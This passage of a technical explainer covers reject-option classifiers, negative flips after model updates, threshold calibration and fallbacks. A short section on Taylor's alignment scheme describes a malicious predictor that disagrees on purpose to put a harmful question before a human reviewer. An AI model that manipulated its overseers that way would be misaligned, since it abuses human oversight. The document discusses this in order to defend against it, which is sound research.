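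Some errors are worse than others. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general form of the rule, which is to find the answer with the lowest expected cost and reject if that cost is higher than the cost of a rejection. Suppose missing a disease costs $1,000, a false alarm costs $20 and a referral costs $5. For a patient with a 1% chance of the disease, the expected cost is $10 for answering "healthy" and $19.80 for answering "ill". Both are higher than the $5 cost of a referral, so the system should refer the patient even though the predictor is 99% sure the patient is healthy.

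A team that can't assign a loss to a rejection can set a target instead, such as at most 2% errors among the accepted answers, or at least 90% coverage. Franc and colleagues prove that the best strategy has the same form in all three cases. It rejects inputs whose expected loss is above a threshold, and only the threshold differs. A rejector's score therefore doesn't have to be a probability, as long as it ranks inputs by expected loss.

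The 0.90 threshold in the example requires true probabilities, but a predictor supplies only estimates. If the new version reports 95% confidence on inputs where it is right 80% of the time, the rule accepts answers with an expected cost of $10 to save $5. Hendrickx and colleagues therefore advise against applying Chow's rule directly to estimated confidences. The team should instead choose the threshold from results on held-out data.

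### Three architectures

Hendrickx and colleagues sort rejectors by what they can read when an input arrives.

| Architecture | What the rejector reads | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated | The input only | Works with any predictor; the predictor doesn't have to run on rejected inputs | Can't react to signs of doubt in the predictor's output |
| Dependent | The predictor's output or internal properties, such as its confidence | Can detect ambiguous inputs; easy to add to an existing predictor | Only as good as the confidence score |
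| Integrated | Predictor and rejector are one model | Training can optimise both together | Usually needs a new training method; the two parts can't be changed independently |

The simplest dependent rejector compares the predictor's confidence with a threshold. An integrated rejector might be a neural network with one output for the answer and another for the decision to reject.

These categories describe how the system runs, which can differ from how it is trained. For example, a team can train a rejector on a record of the predictor's mistakes, then have it assess inputs without using the predictor's output. That rejector counts as separated, even though it has learned something about where the predictor fails.

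### The case for separation after an update

Retraining changes the predictor's confidence as well as its answers. In the example from the section on retraining from scratch, a photograph of a cat gets a logit of 4.0 for "cat", 2.5 for "horse" and 4.2 for the new class "dog". Logits are usually converted into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. This gives "dog" a probability of 50%, so a rejector with a threshold of 90% rejects the wrong answer. If retraining had produced a logit of 7.0 for "dog", its probability would be 94% and the rejector would accept it.

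Ricci and colleagues note that a network can be highly confident in its negative flips, for instance when it relies on a misleading pattern in the training data. Sheng and Lu found that the old model's low confidence only partly explained which correct answers a language model lost, and explained less on harder tasks.

Retraining can also make a confidence score less useful. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) fine-tuned language models for ten epochs and measured after each epoch how well their confidence scores worked for rejecting bad outputs. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is rejecting the worst outputs first, the result fell by as much as 0.29 from one epoch to the next. Which score worked best also changed between epochs, so a team may need a different score after retraining.

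A common fix is recalibration, which uses held-out data to adjust a predictor's confidences to match its accuracy. Most methods change the confidences without changing their order. If a wrong answer has a confidence of 0.94 and a correct one has 0.85, the wrong answer still ranks higher after recalibration, so no threshold can reject it and keep the correct one. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a thesis on withholding predictions, proves that this kind of recalibration can't remove the losses caused by a bad ranking.

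A rejector that reads only the input avoids these problems. When the team retrains only the predictor, the rejector still rejects the same inputs, so staff who handle the rejected cases see the same kinds of case as before.

### The case against it

That stability has a drawback, because a rejector that ignores the predictor can't react to its new mistakes. If the rejector's decisions are unrelated to where the new version fails, rejecting 1,000 of the 10,000 inputs removes about 80 of the 800 errors and withholds about 920 correct answers, and the error rate on the rest is still 8%.

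Hendrickx and colleagues report that separated rejectors usually detect only inputs unlike the training data. To recognise inputs that are ambiguous for the predictor, a separated rejector would have to reproduce the predictor's behaviour without access to the predictor.

Training the rejector on the predictor's mistakes helps only where the team has labels. In Dasgupta and Hsu's four-group example, none of the labels come from the second group, so the rejector's training data includes none of the predictor's confident errors there. If the team also uses those labels to set the threshold, the test won't reveal the problem. Like the flip count, the rejector needs some labels from randomly chosen inputs.

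Rejectors that use distance are a partial exception. A rejector that measures how far an input lies from the nearest labelled example could flag the second group, but one that measures distance from the whole unlabelled pool would miss it, since 5% of the pool lies there.

A team can combine a confidence threshold with a separated rejector and withhold the answer if either one rejects the input. If each rejects 5% of inputs, the combination rejects between 5% and 10%, depending on how much the two overlap.

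### Ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rejection by why an input is risky. Ambiguity rejection applies where the predictor can't separate the classes. A blurred photograph may fit both "cat" and "dog", or the predictor may be too simple to represent the true boundary between the classes. Novelty rejection applies to inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as readings from a broken sensor or scans that show a new disease.

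Low confidence is a reasonable sign of ambiguity but a poor sign of novelty. Logistic regression becomes more confident as an input moves away from the decision boundary, even into regions with no training examples. In a support vector machine, which also separates classes with a boundary, a very small distance from the boundary suggests an ambiguous input, while an unusually large distance suggests an unfamiliar one. Rejecting inputs only when confidence falls below a threshold therefore catches the ambiguous inputs but misses the unfamiliar ones.

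The distinction also affects what to do with a rejected input. An unfamiliar input is worth labelling for the next round of training. Labelling an ambiguous one improves the predictor less, and a person given only the same blurred photograph may do no better than the predictor. The old version is a poor fallback for an input unfamiliar to both versions, but it may be a good one for an input it handled reliably before the update.

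### Signals a rejector can use

Rejectors usually detect unfamiliar inputs by distance or density. One method measures the distance to the k-th nearest training example, and another estimates how probable the input would be under a model of the training data. Hendrickx and colleagues warn that the unfamiliarity score must be able to exceed its highest value on the training examples. Otherwise, a threshold either rejects nothing or also rejects familiar data. These methods are a weak defence against negative flips, because many flips occur on ordinary inputs that the old version handled well.

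A second model can instead learn to predict the first one's errors. Scholz, Hauer and colleagues, in *Improvement of Rejection for AI Safety through Loss-Based Monitoring*, did this in three steps:

1. Run the trained predictor on labelled data that it has not seen, and record its loss on each example.
2. Label each example "high loss" or "low loss".
3. Train a second network to predict that label from the input alone.

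They tested this separated rejector on traffic signs and photographs of clothing, using small networks that were 90.5% and 88.0% accurate, respectively. For comparison, they rejected answers with a confidence below 0.8 on the traffic signs and 0.9 on the clothing. The table gives the withheld answers as shares of all inputs.

| Dataset | Rejector | Errors withheld | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
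| Traffic signs | Confidence threshold | 7.2% | 7.6% |
| | Second network | 7.4% | 37.3% |
| Clothing | Confidence threshold | 10.0% | 19.1% |
| | Second network | 9.9% | 27.2% |

The second network caught some errors at every level of confidence, including those that any confidence threshold would let through. But on traffic signs it withheld five correct answers for each error, while the threshold withheld about one. At the earlier prices of $50 per error and $5 per rejection, errors and rejections on 10,000 traffic signs would cost about $47,600 without a rejector, $18,900 with the threshold and $32,900 with the second network. The network is worth the extra cost over the threshold only if confident errors do much more damage than others, as they might in a car.

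Updating the predictor makes such a network outdated, because the network has learned where the old version fails. Retraining the network requires the new version's losses on labeled examples that the new version was not trained on. Scholz and colleagues set aside 17% to 20% of the training data for this purpose, and those examples might otherwise have improved the predictor.

Disagreement during training is a signal that takes less compute to obtain. In *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2022) save copies of the network, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. They run the checkpoints on each new input and find when the answer settles on the final one. With ten checkpoints, the system accepts "dog" if that is the answer from the third onwards, but rejects it if the answer keeps alternating between "cat" and "dog" until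 the ninth. On standard benchmarks, this method matched or beat the best existing ones.

The method needs no extra training or labels, but each answer requires several runs of the network. It suits images like those that networks learned, forgot and relearned in Daga and Ramu's experiments. It wouldn't help with Dasgupta and Hsu's second group, where every checkpoint could give the same wrong answer.

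### Rejectron and disagreement between models

Separately trained models can also vote, and the system can reject inputs on which they disagree. Chance determines where such models differ, so they may all make the same mistake. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, search for disagreement deliberately. Their algorithm, Rejectron, takes labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled inputs from actual use:

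1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples in the usual way.
2. Search the same family of classifiers for a rival c that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on as many of the new inputs as possible.
3. If the rival disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the new inputs, reject every input on which the two differ.
4. Repeat the search on the inputs that remain, and stop when no rival disagrees on more than ε.

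Each round rejects more than ε of the batch, so with ε = 5% there are fewer than 20 rounds. The search can use ordinary training. The algorithm labels the training examples with h's answers and gives them a very large weight, labels the remaining new inputs with the opposite of h's answers, and trains a classifier on both sets.

In the simple case where the true rule belongs to the family and h makes no mistakes on the training examples, h is wrong on at most ε of the remaining inputs when the search stops. If h were wrong on more, the true rule would agree with it on every training example and disagree with it on more than ε of the remaining inputs. The true rule would then qualify as a rival, and the search would have continued. The algorithm also rejects few inputs that resemble the training data, because every rival agrees with h on all the training examples.

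Goldwasser and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. With n labelled examples, n unlabelled inputs and a probability of at least 1 − δ, the accepted errors make up at most 2ε of inputs like the new ones, and the algorithm rejects at most ε of inputs like the training examples, where

ε = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

The number d, called the VC dimension, measures how flexible the family is. It is 2 for classifiers that answer "positive" inside one interval on a line and "negative" elsewhere. With d = 2, 100,000 labelled examples and δ = 5%, ε is 4.5%, so up to 9% of the new inputs could still get a wrong answer. With d = 1,000,000, the guarantee would allow any number of errors until the team had hundreds of millions of labels.

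The guarantee holds however the new inputs differ from the old ones. For example, a spammer could find one image that the classifier gets wrong and send thousands of copies. A rejector that judges each image alone will accept every copy if it accepts one, whereas Rejectron can react to a dense cluster of them. In a small test with handwritten letters, a variant of the algorithm rejected mostly the letters that an adversary had repeated. When the training data contained only lower-case letters, it rejected mostly capitals.

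But the proof assumes that the correct label for each input stays the same and that some classifier in the family is nearly perfect. If the best classifier is wrong on a share η of inputs, no method can guarantee error and rejection rates much below the order of √η, which is 10% when η is 1%. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn that rejections can affect some groups of people more than others. In such cases they prefer collecting more varied training data or not using the classifier at all.

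### Setting the threshold

Whichever scoring method the team uses, it has to choose a threshold for rejecting inputs. The basic method is to score held-out labelled inputs, sort them by score, and find the threshold with the highest coverage that still meets the target error rate. If the score is less reliable for one class or customer group, separate thresholds can help, but each one needs its own labelled data.

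Conformal prediction is a way to choose the threshold with a guarantee. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, apply it to tasks with two classes. Take a spam filter with 99 held-out labelled emails:

1. Give each held-out email a strangeness score for its correct class, such as 1 minus the probability that the filter assigns to that class.
2. Find the fifth-highest score. Suppose it is 0.80.
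3. For a new email, calculate the score of both "spam" and "not spam", and keep each class whose score is at most 0.80.
4. Use the answer if exactly one class remains. Reject the email if both or neither remain.

An email with a 97% probability of spam has scores of 0.03 for "spam" and 0.97 for "not spam", so the system answers "spam". If the probability is 60%, the scores are 0.40 and 0.60, both classes remain, and the system rejects the email as ambiguous.

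If the new email comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its correct class is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The procedure drops the correct class only if that score is among the top five, which has a 5% probability. The guarantee holds even if the filter is inaccurate or its probabilities are wrong.

However, the 5% applies to all emails, including the rejected ones. When both classes remain, the correct one is always among them. When neither remains, the correct one is always missing. All other errors fall on the accepted answers, so

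error rate of accepted answers = (5% − share with no class) / share with one class.

If 1% of emails keep no class and 60% keep exactly one, this comes to 4% / 60% = 6.7%. A team that wants at most 5% errors among its accepted answers therefore has to start from a stricter level. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that earlier papers had used incorrect versions of this calculation.

They also interpret an empty set as a sign of novelty, but whether it is one depends on the score. Suppose a more accurate filter lowers the fifth-highest score to 0.30. An email with a 60% probability of spam now keeps neither class, so its set is empty, although the email is ambiguous and not necessarily unfamiliar. Distance from known examples of each class would be a better score for detecting unfamiliar emails.

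Very strict targets need more data. Guaranteeing a 1% level takes at least 99 held-out inputs. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) had 82 held-out programming tasks, too few to guarantee that level at any finite threshold, because a new task ranked with those 82 has a 1.2% chance of landing in any given place.

### Resetting the threshold after an update

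The counting argument requires exchangeability, meaning that the held-out inputs and the new input are equally likely to have arrived in any order. An update breaks this if the old version scored the held-out inputs and the new version scores the new input, because the ranking then mixes two scales.

Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, measured the effect of keeping an old threshold after replacing the language model in a system that answers multiple-choice questions with a set of possible answers. The set was supposed to leave out the correct answer at most 10% of the time. With a weaker replacement model, the miss rate averaged 9.9% when they set the threshold on fresh data and 16.4% when they kept the one based on the old model's scores. With a better replacement, an old threshold could make the system reject more than it needs to.

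*ConformalGuard* (2026), a method for deciding when a language model's warning should trigger an action, calls for freezing the new version after an update, collecting and scoring fresh held-out data, and recalculating the threshold before deploying it.

The old held-out inputs already have labels, but reusing them is risky because the retraining loop may have added them to the new version's training data. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (2026) points out that a score fitted to such inputs can give them unusually small values. The resulting threshold lets through too many errors. Labels that people supplied for rejected inputs are also unsuitable on their own, because they come only from cases the old rejector flagged as doubtful.

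Dubey and Huo used 100 fresh labels per update, but the 10% level then holds only on average over all the held-out sets they might have drawn. For a single set, they could certify a limit of 17.5% with high confidence. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for how many harmless inputs a team needs to set a detector's false-alarm rate. Getting within a fraction f of a target rate p takes about 4 / (f² × p) of them. A rejector's false alarms are the correct answers it withholds, so a team that wants to withhold 1% of correct answers, to within a quarter of that rate, would need about 6,400 correct answers.

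Berlin, who works at Cisco, also has to account for other software that uses the score. One program might block an input above a certain value, while another only sends an alert. Retraining changes what those values mean, so Berlin converts each version's raw score to a fixed scale on which 0.5 always corresponds to a false alarm on one harmless input in 1,000. In a test on credit-card fraud, the actual rate at that value was 0.1005%. The evaluation used a single detector, so it doesn't show how accurate the scale stays over a series of updates. A fixed false-alarm rate also doesn't guarantee that the new version catches as many true cases, so the team has to test that separately.

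### Asking a person when good predictors disagree

All these thresholds assume that future inputs resemble the held-out ones. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have looked for a rule that works without this assumption. Paul Christiano asked how active learning could produce a good predictor of a person's answers when the candidates include bad ones. Taylor's *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* simplifies the problem to one with n predictors. One is good, the others may be arbitrarily bad, and nobody knows which one is good.

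Christiano's proposal was to look for questions on which the predictors disagree and put them to the person. Each answer exposes the predictors that got it wrong. Taylor's objection is that a malicious predictor could disagree on purpose about a bizarre question, so that the system shows the person something harmful. Taylor's scheme therefore waits for questions to arise in normal use:

1. When a question arrives, collect the predictions of all the predictors that have done well so far.
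2. If they roughly agree, give their shared answer.
3. If they disagree significantly, ask the person and use that answer.
4. Score every predictor on how well it predicted what the person said.

The scheme is easy to analyse when the questions are yes-or-no and one predictor is never wrong. The system drops any predictor after its first mistake. The predictor that is never wrong always remains, so the remaining predictors are right whenever they all agree. When they disagree, the system asks a person, whose answer eliminates at least one of them. With 100 predictors, the system therefore asks the person at most 99 times and never gives a wrong answer, whatever order the questions come in. If people sometimes answer the same question differently, one answer can't show which predictor is bad, and the system has to ask more often.

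This is an instance of "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning. A KWIK learner must either give a nearly correct prediction or output "I don't know", in which case it receives the true answer. The aim is to limit how often it outputs "I don't know". But Arbital's explanatory article *Reliable prediction* notes that such limits are hard to prove for anything more complicated than a small set of predictors or a class of linear ones.

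A model with only 100 on-off settings has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 10³⁰, so a limit of one question per version is too large to be useful. Some simple families of models have no limit. One example is a threshold on a line, with "negative" to its left and "positive" to its right. If the learner has seen a negative at 0.4 and a positive at 0.6, it doesn't know the answer at 0.5. Once the learner is told that answer, an adversary can choose a point in the half of the gap that is still uncertain, and repeat this forever. Goldwasser and colleagues make the same point about intervals, and Rejectron avoids the problem by processing a whole batch of unlabelled inputs before it rejects any.

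Taylor's scheme also has a practical weakness, because the predictors may disagree when the system can't wait for a person to answer. Taylor suggests predicting which questions are likely to come up and asking about disputed ones early. The search for these questions should be limited so that a malicious predictor can't use it to put a carefully designed question in front of the person.

A team that keeps its old version already has two predictors with good records. In the running example, they disagree on 800 of 10,000 inputs, and sending those to a reliable person would stop all 300 negative flips. It would not catch the 500 inputs on which both versions give the same wrong answer, because Taylor's guarantee holds only if one predictor is always right, a condition neither version meets.

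## What a rejector catches after an update, and what it costs

Asking a person about every disagreement means running both versions on every input. A cheaper rejector reads only the new version's output. Suppose it withholds 1,000 of the 10,000 answers in the running example:

| | All inputs | Withheld | Used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions right | 8,700 | 600 | 8,100 |
| Positive flips | 500 | 100 | 400 |
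| Negative flips | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| Both versions wrong | 500 | 150 | 350 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |

This rejector is much better than chance. The new version is wrong on 30% of the withheld inputs, compared with 8% of all inputs, and the error rate among the answers users receive falls to 5.6% (500 of 9,000). But half of the negative flips still reach users, and the rejector withholds 700 correct answers to stop 300 wrong ones.

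### Where the withheld inputs go

The value of the rejector depends on the fallback. At the earlier prices of $50 for an error and $5 for a person's time, the options compare as follows, if the person is always right and running the old version costs nothing:

| Fallback | Wrong answers | Cost of errors | Cost of people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rejector | 800 | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
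| Old version | 750 | $37,500 | $0 | $37,500 |
| A person | 500 | $25,000 | $5,000 | $30,000 |

Using the old version's answers on the withheld inputs fixes the 150 negative flips but undoes the 100 positive flips. It makes no difference on the other 750, where both versions are right or both are wrong. The net gain is 50 correct answers, which raises accuracy from 92% to 92.5%. A person reviewing the same inputs fixes the negative flips and the 150 errors that both versions make, and keeps the positive flips. Human review is the cheaper fallback until it costs $12.50 per case.

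Falling back to the old version can easily do harm. Sending it a random tenth of the inputs would repair 30 negative flips but undo 50 positive ones. Because there are 5/3 times as many positive flips as negative ones, the rejector avoids adding errors overall only if the share of negative flips it catches is at least 5/3 times the share of positive flips it catches. In the example, it catches 50% of the negative flips and 20% of the positive ones, a ratio of 2.5.

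A better update makes it harder for a fallback to the old version to improve accuracy. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studies language models that judge how relevant a document is to a search query. With one of its prompts, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the old version's correct judgments, but moving back lost 21.8% of the new version's. The judgments that both versions get right are the same in either direction, so these rates imply about 3.9 positive flips for every negative one. To break even on accuracy, a fallback to Llama 3 would need a rejector that catches almost four times as large a share of the negative flips as of the positive ones.

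### Predicting which answers got worse

Sheng and Lu tested whether any of several signals could single out negative flips that well. They used six updates of openly downloadable language models with seven to nine billion weights. Five were ordinary updates: Qwen2 to 2.5, Qwen2.5 to 3, Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 and Gemma 1.1 to 2. They treated the sixth, Llama 2 to 3, as a special case because the new model was much stronger. The six benchmarks were MMLU-Pro and GPQA (multiple-choice questions), GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), and HumanEval and MBPP (short programs).

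| Signal | Versions it needs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | One | The probability of the chosen option, or the average log-probability of a generated text |
| Logit margin | One | The gap between the two highest-scoring options |
| Attention entropy | One | How widely the model spreads its attention over the words of the prompt |
| Output divergence | Both | The difference between the two versions' probabilities for the options |
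| Likelihood drift | Both | The difference between the log-probabilities that the two versions give to the same text |
| Token divergence | Both | The difference between their predictions for each next word, averaged over a text |
| Representation drift | Both | The difference between their internal activations on the same text |

To calculate likelihood drift, for example, both versions score the new version's answer word by word. If the average log-probability is −0.2 under the new version and −0.9 under the old one, the drift is 0.7. A large drift means the old version would have been unlikely to write that answer.

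A signal might only repeat what the new version's confidence already shows. Sheng and Lu therefore measured what each one adds:

1. Take the inputs that the old version answered correctly, and mark those that the new version gets wrong.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts these negative flips from the new version's confidence alone.
3. Fit another that uses confidence and one other signal.
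4. Compare the two on inputs kept out of the fitting, rotating through five parts of the data.

The score is the chance that the regression ranks a random negative flip above a random answer that stayed correct. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

On multiple-choice questions, adding the old version's logit margin or attention entropy rarely improved on the new version's confidence alone, which scored 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro. Adding output divergence raised the score a lot, but that is almost true by definition. Output divergence measures how much the answer changed, and when the old answer is right, any change is a negative flip.

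Generated answers gave a more mixed picture. The table shows the range over the five ordinary updates:

| Benchmark | Score with confidence alone | Change after adding likelihood drift |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.62 to 0.78 | −0.065 to +0.037 |
| MATH | 0.57 to 0.68 | −0.007 to +0.079 |
| HumanEval | 0.42 to 0.80 | −0.112 to +0.215 |
| MBPP | 0.62 to 0.79 | −0.023 to +0.103 |

Likelihood drift improved the score by more than 0.05 in three of the five updates on MATH and three on MBPP. It made little difference on the easier GSM8K problems. Results on HumanEval varied widely, but they are weak evidence either way because each update had only 10 to 17 negative flips there. Sheng and Lu hypothesize that confidence works best when an answer is a single choice, while a long program can look fluent throughout and fail because of one line. Combining all the signals that compare versions seldom beat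 using the best one alone.

Even the good scores overstate what a rejector could do, because the test uses only inputs that the old version answered correctly, and a team in production doesn't know which inputs those are. When Sheng and Lu ranked all the inputs, the score for confidence on MMLU-Pro fell from 0.82–0.85 to 0.59–0.63. The new version also has low confidence on many questions that both versions get wrong and on some that only the new version gets right, and neither kind is a negative flip. Output divergence scored 0.67–0.77 on all inputs, still the best result on this benchmark, but it can't distinguish negative flips from positive ones.

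The drop is probably smaller for a predictor that was already good. The old versions were right on only 28% to 42% of the MMLU-Pro questions, so most inputs in the full ranking couldn't be negative flips. On GSM8K, where two of the old Qwen models were right more than 80% of the time, the scores fell only from 0.76 to 0.74 and from 0.78 to 0.76.

How much the drop matters also depends on the fallback. A rejector that finds both new and old errors is still useful if the fallback is a person, who can correct either kind, but the old version of the predictor can correct only the new ones.

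Sheng and Lu tried that fallback in three cases, sending the riskiest 10% of inputs to the old version:

| Update and benchmark | Negative flips caught by confidence | Negative flips caught by a signal comparing versions | Change in accuracy with the latter (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to 2.5, GSM8K | 40.0% | 26.7% | −0.3 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP | 15.4% | 30.8% | 0.0 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 0.0% | 29.4% | +1.8 |

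Random selection would catch about 10%, so the signals in the third column all do much better than chance. But only the Gemma example produced a clear net gain, and it was small. The fallback repaired five of 17 negative flips and lost about two improvements, a net gain of three programs in 164. Sheng and Lu also chose the signals after seeing the results, so a team that has to choose in advance would probably do worse.

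Most of these signals need output probabilities or internal activations, which companies that sell access to closed models often don't provide. The signals that compare two versions also require running both on each input, which removes much of the saving expected from a simple rejector.

### Mixing the two versions' answers

If both versions are running anyway, the team can combine their outputs on every input instead of switching between them on a few. The simplest rule uses whichever answer has the higher confidence. Li, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Lightweight Approaches to DNN Regression Error Reduction* why this can lower accuracy. The old version is usually less accurate, but its confidence may be just as high, so the rule can choose its wrong answer over the new version's correct one.

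One remedy is to adjust the old version's confidence to match the new version's on a small set of unlabelled inputs, then average the two outputs. This cut negative flips by 48.1% on average without lowering accuracy. If the team has no data, it can add noise to each input and give less weight to the version whose output varies more. That cut negative flips by 32.7% but lowered accuracy by up to 1.8%.

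With labelled data, a network can learn how much weight to give each version. Lai, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Prediction Backward-Compatiblility in NLP Model Upgrade with Gated Fusion*, calculate the logits as

combined = (1 − α) × old / T + α × new,

where T is a constant that scales the old logits and α is a number between 0 and 1. A small added network, the gate, calculates α for each input from the new version's internal representation. Suppose the old version gives a film review a logit of 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", the new version gives 0 and 1, and T is 1. With α = 0.5 the combined logits are 1 and 0.5, so the answer is "positive". With α = 0.9 they are 0.2 and 0.9, and the answer is "negative".

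Lai and colleagues train the new version alone until the last epoch, then add the gate and train both to get the combined answer right. A gate trained from the start would soon learn to rely on the old version, because the new one would still be predicting poorly.

They tested this on updates from the smaller BERT to the larger one and to ELECTRA, a network of the same size with different pretraining. The table shows the negative flip rate. The researchers tuned the weights for the fixed average and used the same ones for every input.

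| Task | New network | New version alone | Fixed average | Gated fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Larger BERT | 2.18% | 1.06% | 0.78% |
| Paraphrases | Larger BERT | 4.12% | 1.67% | 1.18% |
| Questions and passages | Larger BERT | 2.72% | 1.04% | 0.73% |
| Film reviews | ELECTRA | 1.63% | 0.89% | 0.71% |
| Paraphrases | ELECTRA | 3.73% | 3.28% | 2.40% |
| Questions and passages | ELECTRA | 2.82% | 0.98% | 0.81% |

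Gated fusion removed 62% of the negative flips on average, and accuracy stayed within 0.1 points of the new version's. The fixed average already removed 49%, so most of the benefit came from using the old version at all. Two of the test sets are small, with about 900 film reviews and 400 pairs of possible paraphrases, but gated fusion had the lowest rate of negative flips in all six comparisons.

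As with weight interpolation, for every negative flip avoided at equal accuracy, there is one fewer positive flip. In the third row, gated fusion lowered the NFR by 1.99 points and the positive flip rate by 1.97 points, from 4.20% to 2.23%.

It also keeps the old version running. The smaller BERT has about a third as many weights as the larger one, so running both adds roughly a third to the computation, while with ELECTRA the computation doubles. When Lai and colleagues switched off the old version after training, the negative flips returned to about their usual level. Storing the old version's outputs for inputs that users often repeat avoids some of this computation. With ELECTRA on film reviews, stored outputs for 75% of the test inputs brought the NFR down to 0.99%, compared with 0.71% when the old version ran on everything. For each remaining input, the system used the stored output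 of the most similar input.

### When a stored answer should change

Some predictions stay in use for years, such as the tags in a photo collection that its owner searches. When a better model arrives, the owner has to decide which photographs to run it on and whether to replace the old tags, usually without any labels. Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates*, keep a probability for every possible tag and revise it each time a model makes a prediction. They replace a stored tag only if

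probability of the new tag / probability of the stored tag > cost of a negative flip / benefit of a positive flip.

Suppose there are ten possible tags, all equally likely at first. An old model with 80% accuracy tagged a photograph "truck", and a new one with 90% accuracy tags it "deer". If each model spreads its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong tags, the two explanations compare like this:

- If it is a deer, the old model made a particular mistake and the new one was right: (0.2 / 9) × 0.9 = 0.020.
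- If it is a truck, the old model was right and the new one made a particular mistake: 0.8 × (0.1 / 9) = 0.0089.

"Deer" is 2.25 times as probable as "truck". The tag should change from "truck" to "deer" if a negative flip does twice as much harm as a positive flip does good, but not if it does five times as much. If another model with 90% accuracy also answers "deer", the ratio rises by a factor of 0.9 / (0.1 / 9) = 81, to about 182, and the tag should change in both cases.

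The factor of 81 depends on the models making their mistakes independently. Models trained on the same photographs tend to share mistakes, so a second vote for "deer" adds less evidence than that factor implies. Träuble and colleagues accept independence as an approximation. They estimate each model's accuracy on each class from labelled data, which may come from a different source than the photographs.

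They tested the rule on 25,000 ImageNet photographs with 17 models, starting with AlexNet from 2012 and applying 16 updates:

| Rule | Negative flips over all updates | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always replace | 24,214 | 79.2% |
| Majority vote of all models so far | 7,352 | 78.9% |
| Replace at a cost ratio of 2 | 3,368 | 77.1% |
| Replace at a cost ratio of 10 | 2,112 | 77.0% |

Always replacing the tags caused nearly one negative flip per photograph over the series. The strictest rule avoided more than 90% of these flips but left about 550 more photographs with a wrong tag at the end. Someone who looks at the collection only once would prefer to always replace the tags, while an owner who searches it every week might well accept the extra old mistakes. The majority vote looks like the best compromise for many collections, since it avoided 70% of the flips and lowered accuracy by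 only 0.3 points.

The probabilities also help in choosing which photographs to run a new model on. When each update could cover only 10% of the photographs, Träuble and colleagues chose those with the highest entropy. At a cost ratio of 10, final accuracy was 75.2%, less than two percentage points below the accuracy from running every model on every photograph. There were 515 negative flips in total.

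### When the rejector is the update

Adding a rejector can cause negative flips even when the predictor hasn't changed, because the rejector may withhold correct answers that users used to receive.

*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, 2026) counts these losses for a version of Qwen2.5 that answers multiple-choice questions about images. Some questions are unanswerable because the correct answer is missing, the options don't fit the question, or the question doesn't fit the image. For these, the model should choose "none of the above", which is always an option. After fine-tuning on 677 answerable questions, it chose that option for only 54.6% of the unanswerable ones.

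Zhang's method, ReFrain, adds a rejector in three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier, or probe, to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. It reads the logits that the model produces for the first word of its answer.
2. Run the model on held-out answerable questions. Choose the highest threshold that withholds no more of its correct answers than a set budget allows.
3. If a new question scores below the threshold, replace the answer with "none of the above". Otherwise leave it alone.

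The calibration set had 2,406 answerable questions, so a budget of 0.5% allowed 12 lost answers. The usual threshold for such a probe is instead a probability of 0.5, which treats wrongly withholding an answer and wrongly giving one as equally bad. These are the results for a separate set of 5,626 answerable and 5,052 unanswerable questions:

| Threshold | Correct answers lost | Correct abstention on unanswerable questions |
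|---|---|---|
| No rejector | 0 | 54.6% |
| Budget of 0 | 0 | 61.9% |
| Budget of 0.25% | 5 | 71.8% |
| Budget of 0.5% | 8 | 74.1% |
| Budget of 1% | 70 | 82.9% |
| Default probability of 0.5 | 298 | 92.2% |

The same probe can therefore be almost harmless or lose the correct answers to 5.3% of all answerable questions, depending only on the threshold. Which threshold is better depends on how common unanswerable questions are. In Zhang's test set, where almost half of the questions are unanswerable, moving from the 0.5% budget to the default threshold gains 915 correct abstentions and loses 290 correct answers. If only 5% of 10,000 real questions were unanswerable, the same move would gain about 91 correct abstentions and lose about 490 correct answers.

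The rejector can exceed its budget. With a 1% budget, it lost 1.24% of the test questions. Only the zero budget limits the risk of losing a correct answer. Its threshold is no higher than the lowest score of any correct answer in the calibration questions, which form 183 groups with related images. By the ranking argument behind conformal prediction, a new group from the same source has at most a 1/184 chance (0.54%) of containing a correct answer with a lower score and losing it.

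Zhang had used the test set while developing the method, so its results might be too favorable. Zhang therefore froze the model, the probe and both thresholds, then tested them on science diagrams that the project had never used. Neither the zero budget nor the 0.5% budget lost any of the model's 836 correct answers. Correct abstention rose from 21.7% to 41.8% with the zero budget and to 66.1% with the 0.5% budget. The 912 answerable test items were 228 questions with their options in four different orders, so they provide less evidence than 912 separate questions would. Zero losses in 228 independent questions would still be compatible with a true loss rate of about 1.3%.

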